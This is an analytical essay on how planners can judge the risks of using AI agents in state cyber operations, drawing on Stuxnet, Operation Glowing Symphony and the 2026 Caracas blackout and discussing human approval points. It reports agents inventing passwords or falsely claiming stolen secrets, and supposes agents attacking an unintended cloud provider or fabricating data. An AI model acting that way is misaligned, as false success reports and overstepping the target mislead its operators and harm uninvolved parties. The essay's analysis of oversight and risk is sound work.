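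The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (August 2026) lets private companies hack foreign criminal groups under government control. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts. The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or that would count as a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by hacking an American's computer, must stop and report it.

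Such rules depend on someone's estimate of what the operation will do, as do the rules for military operations under Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of a "sensitive" operation, which includes any with a medium or high risk of collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection. Congress hears about other operations in quarterly briefings.

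Officials who underestimate what an AI agent can do may send a dangerous operation through the process meant for safe ones. A planner might rate the risk of collateral damage as low because 20 test runs went well, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a serious risk. It would be safer to treat an unmeasured risk as at least medium.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't fill this gap because it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing and leave commanders less room for judgement.

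### Stuxnet

The planners of Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, reportedly dealt with doubt by testing the code on a copy of the target. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it at its Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges almost identical to Iran's. In 2012 the newspaper's David Sanger reported that the United States had also run tests, using centrifuges of the same type that Libya had given up. Officials brought the rubble of a wrecked machine to the White House to show that the idea could work. Neither government has officially confirmed the operation.

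The code damaged real centrifuges, as the tests had indicated it would, and Iran probably replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines. But tests on centrifuges in a laboratory couldn't show how the code would spread between computers. The operation went wrong when the code escaped, which Sanger says happened on an engineer's laptop in 2010. The tests also couldn't show how quickly Iran would recover, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

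A planner would learn less from testing an AI agent on a copy of the target than Stuxnet's makers learned from testing their code. Stuxnet followed fixed instructions, and its makers could test the exact code they were going to use. An agent chooses its steps anew on each run, so even tests on a perfect copy show only a sample of what it might do. The planner could get around this by having the agent write a sabotage program, testing that program on the copy, and sending it without the agent.

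### Glowing Symphony

In Operation Glowing Symphony, which began in November 2016, Cyber Command attacked Islamic State's online propaganda. According to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, this was the first time the command publicly acknowledged using offensive cyber capabilities.

The planners mainly doubted that they could avoid harming others, because the group kept its material on commercial servers in several countries, next to other customers' data. In 2019 the American broadcaster NPR reported that the team had spent months on small missions to prove to officials that it could delete the group's files without touching anything vital on the same server, such as hospital records. These missions were experiments on real systems, but each also did some useful work against the enemy.

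Officials later disagreed about the results. General Paul Nakasone, who led the task force, told NPR that he knew within the first hour that the operation was succeeding. Ash Carter, who was defence secretary at the time of the operation, wrote in 2017 that he was "largely disappointed in Cyber Command's effectiveness against ISIS". He also complained that intelligence agencies tended to delay or resist the use of the command's tools because they wanted to protect their own intelligence collection.

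Both men could be right. Operators can see within an hour that they have deleted files and locked people out of accounts, but a defence secretary wants to know whether Islamic State can still recruit months later. By then the group was also losing territory, which makes it hard to tell how much of its online decline was due to hacking.

### The Caracas blackout

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise" for turning off the lights in Caracas. In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), former officials and security experts said the blackout looked like the work of military hackers. In June, Rudd confirmed that his command had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" into the operation. He did not say what the effects were, and there is no public evidence that AI agents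 took part.

The planners seem not to have relied on hacking alone. DefenseScoop reported that the Joint Staff had set up a cell before the raid to combine cyber and other non-kinetic effects with ordinary military operations. RUSI notes that American forces could also jam radars from aircraft and short-circuit power lines with graphite bombs. The raid required disabling Venezuela's air defences, which American forces could do with or without a power cut.

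Venezuela's grid was in such poor condition that disrupting it would not have taken exceptional skill, but its condition also made it hard to predict how far a blackout would spread. During a huge blackout in 2019, which most experts blamed on decaying infrastructure, 26 people reportedly died, including six children. A large cyberattack would also have risked exposing the access that the United States needed to keep watching the country afterwards, so an agent that was certain to cause a blackout might still have been the wrong choice.

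### Does automation make failure more likely?

Maschmeyer divides an attack into finding a flaw, turning it into an exploit, manipulating the system and producing the intended effect. He argues that AI helps less and adds more risk of failure with each step. Important targets also tend to have better defences, so attackers need more deception, which AI does badly. An advanced agency might therefore do worse with automation than with its usual methods.

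His evidence is mixed. In June 2025, an AI system called Xbow topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where people report software flaws. It had submitted nearly 1,000 flaws, but a security researcher thought many of them were basic. In the Chinese campaign that used Claude, the agents sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have stolen secrets that were already public. This would worry a planner, who could send the helicopters towards a working radar if an agent wrongly reported success.

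His argument is harder to reconcile with the case of hackers who used AI to steal 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government. He notes that they had to write more than 1,000 prompts, and that another group had stolen over 15 times as much a month earlier without AI. But the amount of data stolen is a poor measure of skill, and a small group did get into government systems.

In a later article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he describes how an agent might attack the target's cloud provider instead of the target, or fabricate the data it was supposed to steal. He also argues that OpenAI's models were discovered quickly at Hugging Face because they took 17,600 actions in four days. But those models had no instructions to hide, so their discovery is little evidence of how quickly an agent told to hide would be found.

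Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* gives reasons to expect more autonomous operations anyway. Skilled staff are scarce. Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as Russia used up its prepared resources. Agents could keep such a campaign going and attack many organisations at once. In Irregular's tests, frontier models' success rate on expert-level challenges also rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to 60% by late autumn.

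Rudd told senators that Cyber Command had a growing series of AI pilot projects, "many of which are having operational impacts today". He gave no success rates, and the projects include defensive work. *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), by the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, describes a more cautious division of labour, in which AI takes over work in "lower risk areas" and people concentrate on specialised skills.

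Much of the disagreement goes away once the kind of operation is clear. Suppose an agent gets into 10% of the networks it attacks and can attack 300 in a month, while a human team gets into 50% but can attack only 20. The agent will get into about 30 networks and the team into about 10. An agency that wants information from anywhere in a large industry should therefore use the agent. The helicopter planner needs to get into one particular radar site, so she should use the team. Maschmeyer is probably right about the planner's operation for now, but newer models could change that quickly, so she should compare the agent and the team on a copy of the site.

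### Ways of acting under doubt

If the planner gives the AI agent only a supporting role, the agent might study the site's network and suggest ways in while people carry out the attack. People can then check its suggestions before acting on them. This arrangement gives up some of the agent's speed, and it is less useful if the agent is better than people at the final steps.

A conventional fallback, such as a bomb, lets a commander use an AI agent she doesn't fully trust. If the agent has a 60% chance of success and the bomb has a 90% chance, trying the agent first and bombing only if it fails gives a combined chance of 96%. But a failed hack may warn the defenders. If that cuts the bomb's chance to 70%, the combined chance is 88%, which is worse than using the bomb alone. Trying the agent first then makes sense only if avoiding the bombing is worth the extra risk of failure.

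She could also choose an effect that the state can undo, such as switching off the power without damaging the equipment. This limits the harm from hitting the wrong system, but only if someone can restore the power in time, since a hospital patient could die during the outage. The state should therefore test its agent's ability to reverse an effect as carefully as its ability to cause one.

Human decision points can stop an agent before it does something irreversible, but they have to be few. At one minute each, approving the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face would have taken a person 12 days of continuous work. The planner could let the agent explore the radar site's network freely but require permission before it enters another network or touches the power controls. For the most dangerous operations, Just Security recommends approval at executive level, with a written risk assessment.

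All of this assumes that the model will be available on the night of the operation. The planner has reason to worry that it won't be, since the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June. NSPM-11, signed the same month, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires them to buy from several suppliers. The ban on unapproved changes also helps the planner because a modified model may no longer perform as it did in her tests.

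The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* identifies contract termination as the backstop. The threat of termination may discourage a company from withdrawing its model, but it wouldn't restore the model while the helicopters were in the air. A copy on the government's own computers would be safer. A second supplier's model would also help if the planner had tested it on the same networks, because her 60% came from trials of the first model.
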